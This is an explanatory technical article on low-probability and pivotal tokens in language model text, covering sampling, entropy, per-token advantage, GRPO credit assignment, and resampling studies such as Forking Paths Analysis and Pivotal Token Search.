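# Low-probability decision points in language model text and their use for oversight and credit assignment

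## How sampling makes a model's texts diverge

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the next step starts from the longer text. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question.

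Most of these draws affect only the wording, but a few affect the result, such as whether a calculation is correct, how a story develops, or whether an automated assistant deletes a file. A *decision point* is a position where the choice of token substantially changes the probabilities of the possible results. Developers who train models by rewarding correct answers want to find decision points because they need to know which tokens led to the reward, a problem called credit assignment. People who supervise models at work also want to find them, because nobody can read everything a model writes. An unlikely token is not necessarily an important one, so searching for tokens to which the model gave a low probability is an obvious but imperfect way to find decision points. Describing how a token's probability relates to its importance takes a little probability theory.

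*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the process with a question about the current British head of state. A model that reasons before it answers may begin "The current year is", and the next token may be "2024" or "2021". The answer then tends to be King Charles after "2024" and Queen Elizabeth after "2021". A *prefix* is the prompt plus all the text written up to some point. A *rollout* is one complete continuation sampled from the prompt or from a prefix. *Resampling* means generating many rollouts from the same prefix, and the *outcome distribution* is the share of those rollouts that ends in each answer.

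Suppose the model gives "2024" a probability of 0.97 and "2021" a probability of 0.03. Suppose also that 80% of the rollouts that pass through "2024" name the King, and the rest go wrong for other reasons. Of the rollouts that pass through "2021", 10% recover and name the King.

A setting called temperature changes how often the rare token turns up. The network first produces a score s(w) for each token w, and a formula that appears in a University of Washington lecture on language models turns scores into probabilities:

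P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σᵥ exp(s(v)/T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the 0.97 and 0.03 hold at T = 1, then at T = 0.5 the chance of "2021" falls to about 0.1%, and at T = 2 it rises to about 15%. As T approaches zero all the probability moves to the top-scoring token, the *greedy token*, and the model should write "2024" every time.

In practice, texts can diverge even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to how servers batch requests. The batch size changes the order in which chips add numbers, and because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can decide which one the model picks, and all later text then builds on a different prefix. The website tianpan.co, in *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism*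 (2026), reports that when the company sent 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero, it got 80 different texts, which first diverged around token 103. With routines whose arithmetic does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts matched. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that one reasoning model's accuracy under greedy choice varied by up to 9% depending on the number and type of chips and the batch size.

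### Improbable, uncertain, consequential

The *surprisal* of a sampled token is −log₂ P(w), in bits. "2024" at probability 0.97 has a surprisal of 0.04 bits, and "2021" at 0.03 has 5.06. The *entropy* of a position is the surprisal to expect there before the draw:

H = −Σ P(w) log₂ P(w)

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) uses this definition, up to the base of the logarithm. The year has an entropy of 0.19 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split between two tokens. Most tokens have low entropy. When *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) ranked the tokens of reasoning texts by entropy, the lowest 60% contributed almost nothing to the total.

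Surprisal measures how improbable the sampled token was, and entropy measures how uncertain the next token was before sampling. Neither measures how the choice affects the rest of the text. So a token can be improbable, a position can be uncertain, and a choice can be consequential, each without the other two. The last column of this table gives the share of rollouts that end correctly after each option. The numbers are again invented.

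| Case | Options and probabilities | Token sampled | Surprisal | Entropy | Success after each option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable only | "Okay" 0.97, "Alright" 0.03 | "Alright" | 5.06 bits | 0.19 bits | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| Uncertain only | "Wait" 0.50, "Let" 0.50 | "Wait" | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.99 and 0.99 |
| Consequential only | "2024" 0.97, "2021" 0.03 | "2024" | 0.04 bits | 0.19 bits | 0.80 and 0.10 |

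The "Alright" case is common in real texts. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) lists "Okay", "Alright" and "Just" among the most frequent low-probability tokens and describes them as largely interchangeable without effect on the reasoning. It calls them "decision-point tokens", meaning only that the wording branches there. The "Wait" case comes from *BRIAR*, in which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that reasoning models often keep checking an answer after they have settled it. Entropy is high while the model phrases these checks, although almost every continuation already ends correctly. In the year case, the model wrote a highly predictable token at a position with very low entropy, but a different token there would have made the answer wrong.

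Some researchers shorten reasoning texts by cutting tokens according to their entropy. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus among them on whether high-entropy tokens mark genuine forks or only show that the model is unsure.

### How much of the outcome each token decides

Let R be 1 if a text ends correctly and 0 otherwise. The *success probability* pₜ is the chance that R = 1 given the prompt and the first t tokens. It starts at p₀, the model's success rate on the prompt, and is 1 or 0 by the last token. Because pₜ depends on the model and the temperature as well as the prefix, a stronger model continuing from the same prefix might well have a higher pₜ.

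The *advantage* of token t is the change it makes:

Aₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁

In reinforcement learning generally, an action's advantage is how much it raises the expected reward above what it was before the action. *TPPO* (2026) and *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) both derive the simpler form for text. That form holds because the only reward comes at the end and adding a given token to a given prefix always produces the same longer prefix.

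Before the model writes the year, the chance of success is 0.97 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.779. "2021" therefore has an advantage of 0.1 − 0.779 = −0.679, and "2024" has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.779 = +0.021. The two advantages sum to zero when weighted by their probabilities.

They always cancel, and a useful result follows from that in three steps.

1. The success probability before a draw is the average of the success probabilities after it, weighted by how likely each token is. So the expected advantage of the next token is zero, whatever the prefix. A sequence with this property is a *martingale*, the mathematician's model of a fair game, in which a gambler's expected fortune after the next bet equals the present one.
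2. The advantages along one text add up to R − p₀, because every intermediate value cancels. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, describe this sum as a credit budget for the tokens to share.
3. Square that sum and average it over all rollouts. On one side stands the variance of the outcome, which for a right-or-wrong result is p₀(1 − p₀). On the other stand the squared advantages, plus products of advantages at different positions. Each product averages to zero, because the earlier advantage is already known when the later token arrives, and the later one has an expected value of zero from there.

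What remains is

p₀(1 − p₀) = Σₜ E[Aₜ²]

Yang and colleagues prove this for a whole text. *TRACE* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves it from any prefix onward, so the remaining variance is pₜ(1 − pₜ), where pₜ is the probability of success at that point. Once pₜ reaches 0.99, only 0.0099 is left for all the remaining tokens together, so the self-checks in the table cannot matter much, however uncertain their wording.

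"A few tokens determine where texts diverge" now means that a few positions account for most of the sum, which could be false. For a prompt with even odds of success and a response of 1,000 tokens, if every token contributes equally, each one typically changes the probability of success by about 1.6 percentage points, and none stands out as a decision point. If five positions account for the whole sum equally, each typically changes the probability by about 22 points. Because the sum never exceeds 0.25, a rollout can contain at most 6.25 tokens on average that change the probability by 20 points or more, however long the text is. Large changes are therefore rare in long texts, but researchers have to measure whether they or the small changes account for most of the sum.

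Zou and colleagues sampled continuations from prompts and intermediate turns as the model Qwen3-8B answered questions that require combining facts from several documents. Many of these starting points had success rates near 0 or 1, and a small subset accounted for much of the remaining uncertainty. This locates the stretches of text where the outcome is still uncertain but doesn't identify the tokens that settle it.

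Given the prefix just before the year, the outcome variance is 0.779 × 0.221 = 0.172. The choice of year contributes 0.97 × 0.021² + 0.03 × 0.679² = 0.0143, or about 8%. The other 92% comes from later tokens, mostly in texts that contain "2024" and still have a one-in-five chance of going wrong. If the model were equally likely to choose either token, and each had the same consequences as before, average success would drop to 0.45. Each token would then move it up or down by 0.35, and the choice would contribute 0.1225 of the total variance of 0.2475, or about 49%.

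So a rare token can ruin one text but explain little of the variation across texts. Anyone investigating a failure that contains "2021" should attribute it to that token. Only about 12% of the failures contain it, though, and stopping the model from ever writing it would raise the success rate from 77.9% to 80%.

The same averaging ties advantage to token probability:

Aₜ = (1 − P(w)) × (success after w − average success after the alternatives)

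For "2021" this is 0.97 × (0.1 − 0.8), and for "2024" it is 0.03 × (0.8 − 0.1). A token with a probability of 0.97 cannot change the estimated chance of success by more than 3 percentage points, because the earlier estimate already mostly accounted for it. A token with a probability of 0.03 can change it by anywhere from 0 to 97 points. A large advantage therefore requires a token that was not close to certain, but a low probability is not enough to produce one. This is also why "2024" earns hardly any credit for the result in the table, even though it is at a decision point.

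Differences in wording, by contrast, can be measured from token probabilities alone. In *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) study the gap at each step between the sampled token and the probabilities the model had assigned. The running total of these gaps is also a martingale, and its expected squared size equals the expected sum of 1 − P(w) over the sampled tokens. By that measure, the choice between "Okay" and "Alright" and the choice between "2024" and "2021" each contribute 0.058.

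### The same credit for every token

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes several responses to a question, the program gives each a reward, usually 1 or 0, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the tokens of good responses more probable and those of bad responses less probable. In this setting, researchers call the model a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token.

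A common algorithm for the job is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of G responses to the same question and gives response i the advantage

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the response then receives this one number. Suppose a model answers the head-of-state question ten times and gets eight right. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.4, so each token of a right answer gets +0.5 and each token of a wrong answer gets −2. In a wrong answer that contains "2021", the year gets −2, and so do "The", "current" and the full stop. In the occasional answer that writes "2021" and recovers, the mistaken year gets +0.5 along with everything else. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question with a maximum length of 1,024 tokens, which means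 64 numbers to grade as many as 65,536 tokens.

Li and colleagues object that this dilutes the signal. If only k of a response's T tokens were responsible for the result, they argue, uniform credit shrinks the signal on those tokens by a factor of k/T and feeds noise to all the others. Pang and Wang give a reason to doubt the first half of that. They show that with large groups, GRPO's average update is the same as if each token had received its own true advantage Aₜ, apart from a common factor of 1/√(p₀(1 − p₀)). Neutral tokens turn up in right and wrong answers alike, and the pushes on them cancel. In the example, "The" opens all ten answers, and eight pushes of +0.5 against two of −2 come to nothing. (The original GRPO also divides by the length of each response, so the cancellation is exact only when the answers are equally long.)

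Pang and Wang have the stronger argument about the average update, but noise is still a problem. A group of ten or 64 responses is a small sample, and most tokens in it do not recur in enough answers for their positive and negative updates to cancel. A neutral phrase that happens to appear in two wrong answers gets the full penalty. Better credit assignment would reach the same target with fewer rollouts.

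The direct way to obtain Aₜ is to resample from every position, as *Cliff Tokens* (2026) does to find where mathematical solutions go wrong. The number of tokens this generates grows with the square of the text's length, because a longer text has more positions and a longer continuation from each. Fifty rollouts from every position of a 1,000-token response, averaging 500 tokens each, come to 25 million tokens, and an estimate of success near 0.5 would still have a standard error of 7 percentage points. Surprisal and entropy are by-products of generating the original text and require no resampling. If they could identify most of the positions with large advantages, a training run could concentrate its credit and extra rollouts there, and a reviewer could check a few steps in a long record in time to stop the next one.

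## Resampling a text at every token to find where it forks

Resampling from every position takes a lot of compute, but researchers need it as a reference because they can judge a quicker signal, such as entropy, only against measured outcome distributions. Bigelow and colleagues, whose 2024 paper supplied the head-of-state example, introduced a resampling procedure called Forking Paths Analysis and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They used it to test whether replacing one token with another probable one can greatly change what a model goes on to write. They tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that returned token probabilities along with its text.

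### From one text to thousands

The procedure has five steps.

1. The model answers a question by taking the greedy token at each position. The result is the *base text*. Software records the probabilities of the leading alternatives at every position.
2. At each position, the software keeps up to ten candidate tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%.
3. For each candidate, it joins the prompt, the base text up to that position and the candidate itself, and has the model write 30 continuations.
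4. A second model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads each continuation and extracts the final answer. Short scripts then tidy the answers, so that "1" and "1.0" count as the same number.
5. The software turns the answers into outcome distributions.

There are two kinds of outcome distribution. Let R(s) be a list with a 1 for the answer that continuation s reached and a 0 for every other answer. The distribution after a particular token w at position t is the average over its S continuations:

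o_(t,w) = (1/S) Σₛ R(s)

The distribution at position t as a whole weights these by the probability of each token:

o_t = Σ_w P(w) o_(t,w)

This is the same kind of average that gave a 0.779 chance of success just before the model wrote the year.

The distribution o_t gives the probability of each answer before the model picks token t, and o_(t+1) gives it after the base text's token t. The change in the correct answer's probability from o_t to o_(t+1) is the advantage Aₜ. The method tracks this change for every possible answer, whereas *Cliff Tokens* needs only the success probability.

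Unlike the plain average above, the formula printed in the paper multiplies each continuation's answer by the probability of that continuation. If the model has already drawn the continuations at random, probable ones turn up more often, so this weighting counts their probability twice. The probability of a long text is a product of many token probabilities, so it varies enormously between texts, and a few continuations out of 30 could dominate the result. It is unclear whether the software used this weighting. Much of the noise analysis below assumes that it counted continuations equally.

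A base text of 200 tokens, with two candidates per position and 30 continuations per candidate, needs 12,000 continuations. At an average of 100 tokens each, that is 1.2 million tokens. The actual figure was about a million tokens, or $2, per base text, so the group used only about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, call this cost a major drawback and instead try to predict the outcome distribution from the model's internal activations.

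### Finding the breaks

To locate forks automatically, Bigelow and colleagues first reduce each distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start:

y_t = ‖o_t − o_0‖

The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences. It ranges from 0 to about 1.41, the distance between certainty in one answer and certainty in a different answer.

They then apply *Bayesian change point detection* using BEAST, a program that came from the analysis of satellite images over time. BEAST assumes that the series consists of segments, each a straight line plus noise, with abrupt breaks between them. It randomly samples many numbers and placements of breaks, then returns the probability that a break occurred at each token and the probability of each total number of breaks. A text counts as having a change point if having at least one break is at least nine times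 as probable as having none. Because the segments may slope, a gradual drift in the distribution from one answer to another doesn't necessarily count as a break.

The program rescales every series before fitting, so when little happened in a text, small fluctuations in its flat series grew into apparent breaks. To counter this, the researchers tuned a noise setting by hand and added random noise with a variance of 0.03 (a standard deviation of about 0.17) to the series. That is enough noise to hide small breaks, whether or not they are real.

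Reducing a distribution to its distance from the start also discards information. If three answers begin with equal shares, certainty in A and certainty in B lie equally far from the start, and a sudden switch from A to B leaves y_t unchanged. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, prove a similar point about entropy: two texts can have identical entropy throughout while different answers gain and lose support. They resampled sixteen open models at selected prefixes and compared each distribution with the one before it, which does register a switch from A to B. From these step sizes Jₖ, over K steps, they compute

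PR = (Σ Jₖ)² / (K Σ Jₖ²)

This measure equals 1 when every step moves the distribution equally and 1/K when only one step moves it, so it measures how concentrated the changes are. But because a measured distance is never negative, sampling error adds a little apparent movement to every step where the distribution barely changes, which makes the changes look more evenly spread than they are.

### Turns that the base text did not take

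A change point marks where a token in the base text changed the likely outcome. There may also be points where a different token would have led to another outcome, but if that token was unlikely, o_t changes only slightly when the text continues without it. To count these missed alternatives, Bigelow and colleagues apply *survival analysis*, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live.

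The *hazard* h(t) is the total probability of the alternative tokens at position t whose distributions o_(t,w) differ from the base token's by more than a threshold ε. The main threshold is 0.6, which for a question with two possible answers means a shift of at least 42 percentage points. The survival rate S(t) is supposed to be the chance of getting past the first t positions without drawing any such alternative.

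The paper prints this as

S(t) = 1 − h(1) × h(2) × … × h(t)

which is wrong. The product is the chance of drawing a hazardous token at every position, so the formula gives the chance of avoiding one at least once. A single position with no hazard makes the product zero and the survival rate exactly 1, whatever happens elsewhere. The standard formula, which *Deep Learning for Survival Analysis* (2023) gives, multiplies the chances of escaping each hazard:

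S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

With a hazard of 5% at each of 30 positions and none elsewhere, the standard formula gives 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, while the printed formula gives 100%. The published curves fall steadily to final values mostly below 30%, which is consistent with the standard formula, so the error is probably a misprint rather than a calculation mistake.

Even the correct formula assumes that generation returns to the base text after each harmless substitution. In practice, a model that draws a different token continues from a different prefix, which has its own hazards. S(T), the value at the last token, therefore summarizes how many risky alternatives there are along one text. It is not the probability that a fresh sample would reach the same answer.

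### What the seven tasks showed

| Task | What the model had to do | Texts with a change point | Mean S(T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| StoryCloze | Write a short story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |
| GSM8k | Solve a mathematical word problem | 27% | 0.18 |
| AQuA | Solve a multiple-choice word problem | 30% | 0.33 |
| HotpotQA | Answer a question by chaining several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
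| MMLU | Answer a multiple-choice exam question | 43% | 0.13 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |

These shares are rough because each task had only 30 texts. The 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 44% for GSM8k and 27% to 61% for MMLU, so the order of the middle four tasks may be due to chance. The difference between the coin task and the letter task is far too large to be due to chance.

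One HotpotQA question required identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer is Robin Tunney, and for the first 33 tokens Tunney was the most common answer among the continuations. At token 34 the base text instead named Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967, and from then on nearly all the continuations answered Sara. If that token had been "Robin" instead of "Mia", the continuations would have ended in quite different answers. A few words later the base text also placed Sara in a film she did not appear in, but this second error did not change the outcome.

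An estimate of the model's confidence would be about 40% at the first token of this text and nearly 100% at the last. Both estimates are accurate at those points, and almost all of the increase happens at one token. Greedy decoding also did badly here because it chose the most probable next word, which led away from the answer the model gave most often when it sampled from the start.

Other forks occurred at tokens that carry no facts. In a word problem about electricity, the most common answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by". Both are wrong. The correct answer, 21, had been the most common at the start of the text. A person checking the solution for errors would have no reason to examine the parenthesis.

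Some change points are real forks but less interesting, because they occur where the model states its answer, which is an obvious place to look. In a physics question, the distribution stayed uncertain until the model began to write its result, when "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. It wrote 9.8, although the equation in its previous sentence gives 8.9, the correct option. In the letter task, the distribution usually stayed spread out until the final letters appeared, then collapsed. AQuA and MMLU also had many change points near the end. A large part of the 63% therefore reflects a task in which the answer remains largely unsettled until the model writes it down.

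In HotpotQA, the extraction model sometimes recorded different wordings of the same answer as separate outcomes, so a change in wording could look like a change in the answer. In StoryCloze, where no answer is correct, the distribution often shifted gradually from one ending to the other. A method that looks for abrupt changes will miss these shifts, even when the outcome changes completely.

The survival rates are harder to believe than the change points. Bigelow and colleagues report that most texts in the coin task had a fixed outcome from the beginning, yet the mean survival rate was only 0.20. These results conflict, because a text whose answer is certain throughout contains no hazards and has a survival rate of 1. A hazardous alternative has a probability of at least 5% and lowers the leading answer's share by at least 42 points, so where one exists, that share in o_t cannot be above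 about 98%. Perhaps a small minority of contrary answers persisted in many coin texts without producing a change point, or the extraction model extracted some answers incorrectly.

Across all the tasks, the number of change points in a text had almost no correlation with its survival rate. Bigelow and colleagues infer that the two analyses find different forks. This is possible, since change points reflect turns the text took, while the survival rate reflects turns it avoided. An equally simple explanation is that at least one of the two measures contains a lot of error.

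### Alternatives below 5%

Because of its 5% cutoff, the study provides limited evidence about low-probability tokens. In the head-of-state example, the token "2021" had a probability of 3%, so Forking Paths Analysis would have skipped it and reported no fork there, even though that token usually ruins the answer.

Tokens under the probability cutoff can't enter through the base text either, because it consists of greedy tokens. Ordinary sampling does draw them. If they together hold 2% of the probability at each position, a sampled text of 200 tokens contains four of them on average. The study compares the greedy text only with likely alternatives, so it doesn't test these improbable tokens. Bigelow and colleagues excluded them deliberately, since almost any text will fork if someone forces a strange enough word into it, and they wanted to study tokens the model was likely to write. Their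 results therefore neither support nor undermine the idea that very improbable tokens are unusually consequential.

Lowering the cutoff would take much more compute. A token with a probability of 0.1% needs as many continuations as one with 50% to reach the same precision, and there are far more low-probability tokens.

### How much of the movement is noise

With 30 continuations per token, a plotted outcome distribution changes at nearly every position, partly because of the model and partly because the sample is small. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects. They used the 100 questions of tinyMMLU, a reduced version of MMLU, and two open models with 8 billion parameters. They resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that writes much longer texts, at every sentence. They collected 200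 continuations per candidate token instead of 30, and 1,000 for two development questions. The dataset contains 1.77 billion tokens. Silico, an AI agent from Goodfire, carried out the research and drafted the paper under human direction.

The mathematics of the noise is simple. If 40% of all possible continuations end in A, then drawing 30 of them is like rolling a loaded die 30 times. The counts follow a *multinomial distribution*, the generalization of coin tossing to more than two results. For answer k, the variance of the estimated o_t is

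Σ_w P(w)² × o_(t,w,k) × (1 − o_(t,w,k)) / S

where o_(t,w,k) is the share of answer k after token w. The error is the square root of this, so it shrinks as 1/√S: halving it takes four times as many continuations.

To check this, Bigelow and colleagues split their samples into separate batches and measured the disagreement between batches by *total variation distance*, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A 1/√S law has a slope of −0.5 on a plot with logarithmic axes. The measured slopes were −0.49 for the questions with 1,000 continuations and −0.48 for both models on the full set. The disagreement was also within about 2% of what the multinomial formula predicts.

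That result was almost guaranteed, because independent draws from a fixed distribution have multinomial noise by definition. The test mainly confirms that the sampling software works, and also indicates that it counted continuations equally. The finding about language models is that, once hundreds of continuations per token had reduced the noise, the curves were smooth almost everywhere, with sharp changes at a few positions. If they had stayed jagged, that would have meant the model's eventual answer depended a little on each word.

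### Smoothing without erasing the forks

If the true curve is flat between forks, samples from neighbouring positions measure nearly the same thing, so an analyst can pool them. The estimator in *Forking Fast* does this in three stages.

1. An algorithm called PELT searches for the set of break points that best explains the answer counts. It charges a penalty for every break, so it adds one only when the fit improves enough.
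2. Within each segment, the estimator averages the counts from nearby positions. Weights fall off along a bell curve with distance, and no averaging crosses a break.
3. Cross-validation picks the penalty and the width of the bell curve. The software sets aside a fifth of the continuations, fits the model to the rest, and keeps the settings that best predict the part it set aside.

The overall error understates how much the breaks matter. Smoothing without breaks kept 93% to 96% of the improvement in average accuracy but blurred the forks. In one example from the reasoning model, the error was 0.27 without breaks and 0.009 with them.

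Smoothing helps most when there are few continuations at each resampled token. For Llama, with resampling at every token, five smoothed continuations were as accurate as 22 times as many raw ones, 30 were as accurate as 7.3 times as many, and 100 as only 1.6 times as many. When the researchers resampled every fourth token, the multipliers fell to 5.0, 3.3 and 1.0. They report that combining smoothing with wider spacing can cut the total number of continuations to about an eighth with a small increase in error, for example by sampling 15 at every fourth token instead of 30 at every token.

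Near forks, with 30 continuations, the error rate rose from 0.067 when resampling every fourth token to 0.094 at every eighth and 0.159 at every sixteenth. It stopped rising at wider spacings because the analysis was already missing the fork.

Smoothing beat the raw data where neighbouring distributions differed by at least 0.10, lost its advantage at 0.15, and did slightly worse than the raw data at 0.20. This is probably because a break placed one or two tokens off mixes in counts from the wrong side, which causes a larger error when the jump is larger. Large jumps are also easy to see in the raw data. The estimator is therefore good at removing false forks and tracing moderate ones, but finding the exact token behind a large change is better done by drawing more continuations around it. The estimator's uncertainty ranges don't help in deciding where to do that, because ranges that should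 have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only 48% to 64% of the time.

### The 2024 results in this light

Suppose a text is equally likely to reach either of two answers, and we resample it at positions where one token holds nearly all the probability. With 30 continuations per position, each estimate of an answer's probability has a standard error of 9 percentage points, and the difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard error of 13. Neighbouring estimates will then differ by 20 points or more about 15% of the time, even if the true odds don't change. With 200 continuations per position, differences that large almost never occur by chance.

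The variance identity implies that the squared advantages along a text add up to at most 0.25 on average. But in a text that stays near even odds for 200 tokens, the noise from using 30 continuations per position produces an apparent total of 3.3, thirteen times the maximum. With 200 continuations per position, the noise still adds 0.5, twice the maximum. Squaring the raw differences to measure how much of the outcome a few tokens decide therefore mostly adds up sampling error. Because this error is spread evenly over the text, no token appears to matter much. To remove the bias, one can split the continuations at each position into two independent halves, estimate each change separately from each half, and multiply the two estimates.

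The change points are more reliable than this suggests, because the detection model looks for a lasting shift in level. Twenty positions on one side of a break include at least 600 continuations, which reduces the standard error to 2 points. Noise can't plausibly explain the Mia Sara fork, where confidence goes from 40% to a sustained 100%. The evidence is much weaker for breaks near the end of a text or between two moderate levels, and the false alarms in quiet series show that the program could find structure in noise.

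In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues checked whether they had enough samples by rerunning the detection on 10 to 20 of the 30 continuations, and found similar numbers of change points. That shows they could have saved money by drawing fewer samples, but it is weak evidence that the change points are right. A subset of 20 makes up two-thirds of the full set, and agreement between their counts does not show that either matches the count from 1,000 continuations.

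The survival analysis lacks this protection because it compares single tokens without pooling their neighbours. Its high threshold helps if the continuations are weighted equally, since noise then produces a gap of 42 points between two even distributions only about once in a thousand comparisons. But if the software applied the weights in the printed formula, the 30 continuations carried only as much information as five, and the rate would be closer to one in five. Until someone recalculates the survival rates with equal weights, they are weak evidence that a model is often one token away from a very different answer.

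*Forking Fast* did not rerun GPT-3.5 or six of the seven tasks, so nobody has corrected the original percentages, but its own data allow a rough comparison. It found differences of at least 0.20 between neighbouring distributions in 21 questions and of at least 0.15 in 35, though with 200 continuations a few of those 35 could still be due to chance. The models and definitions differ from those behind the 43% for MMLU, but both sets of results suggest that sharp forks exist and that a substantial share of texts have none. The newer work undermines the earlier picture of constant small jumps between forks.

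A limit on the length of continuations can make later points in a text look better than earlier ones, and sampling more continuations doesn't fix this. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut reasoning texts at various points and let two small models continue for up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, four times from each point. A "breakthrough" was the first point from which at least three of the four attempts succeeded, provided the next point also passed. Four attempts are very few, since with a true success rate of 50%, three or more will succeed 31% of the time. But many of the breakthroughs that were not due to chance were due to the token limit. When Bulut raised it to 4,096 tokens, one of the models could solve the same problems from the first 16 tokens of its text. The later prefixes had seemed better because they left less of the solution to write, so the rest fit within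 1,024 tokens.

Bulut then compared each prefix with a fresh start given the same total number of tokens. Among 178 combinations of problem and model, only one prefix reached a success rate that new attempts could not match with a moderately larger budget. This test measures whether the text so far is worth keeping, not whether one token changed the answer, so it doesn't cast doubt on a sudden turn to Mia Sara. It is relevant to *Forking Fast*, which stopped Llama's continuations at 400 tokens and the reasoning model's at 1,536. *Forking Fast* counts unfinished continuations as "Other", and in one of the reasoning model's published forks, the change is that continuations stop reaching any answer.

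## Finding the single tokens where a correct solution goes wrong

Sampling completions from every position of a response takes too much compute when building a training set from thousands of questions. When software can check the answers, though, researchers need only the probability of success from each position they test, and they can search for the places where it changes. If this probability is mostly flat between forks, as Bigelow and colleagues found in *Forking Fast*, comparing it at two distant positions should reveal whether a fork lies between them.

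### Pivotal Token Search

Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) describe a search of this kind in *Phi-4 Technical Report*. They used it to train phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model. They call a token *pivotal* if it changes the probability of success by at least a chosen amount, such as 0.2. Their method, Pivotal Token Search, takes a complete response and works as follows.

1. Estimate the success probability at the two ends of the response by sampling completions and checking their answers.
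2. If the two estimates differ by less than the gap, discard the segment.
3. Otherwise split the segment in two, estimate the success probability at the split, and treat each part in the same way.
4. When a segment that passes the test is down to one token, keep that token as pivotal.

If a 1,024-token response has one sharp change, binary search can locate it with ten estimates between the two ends, while a full analysis requires an estimate at every position.

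Abdin and colleagues estimated the probability of success after each token of a solution that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote to a competition mathematics problem, using 529 completions per position. The success probability began at 0.31. The word "negative" made success likely, and a later token, "(a", put it at risk again. Neither was the most probable token at its position. "Negative" had a probability of 0.31, compared with 0.66 for "product", and "(a" had 0.12, compared with 0.88 for "(b". Many other tokens in the solution were much less probable than "negative" but had little effect on the result.

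The search produces training data for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which takes pairs of responses to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected, and adjusts the model to make the accepted response more probable relative to the rejected one. When the pairs are whole responses, DPO has the same credit problem as GRPO. The GPT-4o solution ended correctly, so using it as an accepted response would also train the model to write "(a", which nearly led to a wrong answer. The effect would be strong because the token was improbable.

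A pair from Pivotal Token Search avoids this. Its prompt is the question plus the response up to the pivotal position, and its two "responses" are single tokens. The accepted token raises the probability of success and the rejected one lowers it, but the rejected token doesn't have to be an error. In one published pair, the model can clear the fractions in an equation by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator. Both methods are valid, but this model reaches the right answer more often when it cross-multiplies.

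Abdin and colleagues built about 250,000 such pairs, more than half of them from multiple-choice questions. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly 20% to 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard questions. The variance identity explains this rarity, since its total, p₀(1 − p₀), is 0.25 for a question the model answers correctly half the time but less than 0.05 for one it answers correctly 5% of the time.

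Training on these pairs raised phi-4's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 47.3 to 53.6, and its score on the MATH benchmark from 77.1 to 80.5. A second round used about 850,000 pairs of whole responses that GPT-4o had judged. That round alone gave 52.4 on GPQA and 77.6 on MATH, and the two rounds together gave 56.1 and 80.4. On MATH, the single-token pairs account for the whole combined gain. But Abdin and colleagues did not try whole-response pairs built from the same questions, so the gain may come from training on questions with verified answers rather than from isolating single tokens.

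### Drops that the search misses

Abdin and colleagues say that the search finds every pivotal token if the success probability is nearly monotone, meaning that it moves almost entirely in one direction. But if one token cuts the probability from 0.7 to 0.3 and a later token in the same segment restores it to 0.7, the probabilities at the two ends of the segment match, so the search discards the segment and misses both tokens. They also say that the search never returns a non-pivotal token, which is true only if the probability estimates are exact.

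Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, checked how often solutions meet the condition. They prove that the success probability, averaged over solutions that end correctly, never falls from one token to the next, but it can fall within a single solution. They split each correct solution from six models into 20 chunks, ran 128 rollouts from each boundary, and called a solution monotone if no chunk lowered the success probability by more than 10 points. Only 15% to 45% of correct solutions were monotone on AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, and 30% to 45% on the easier MATH-500.

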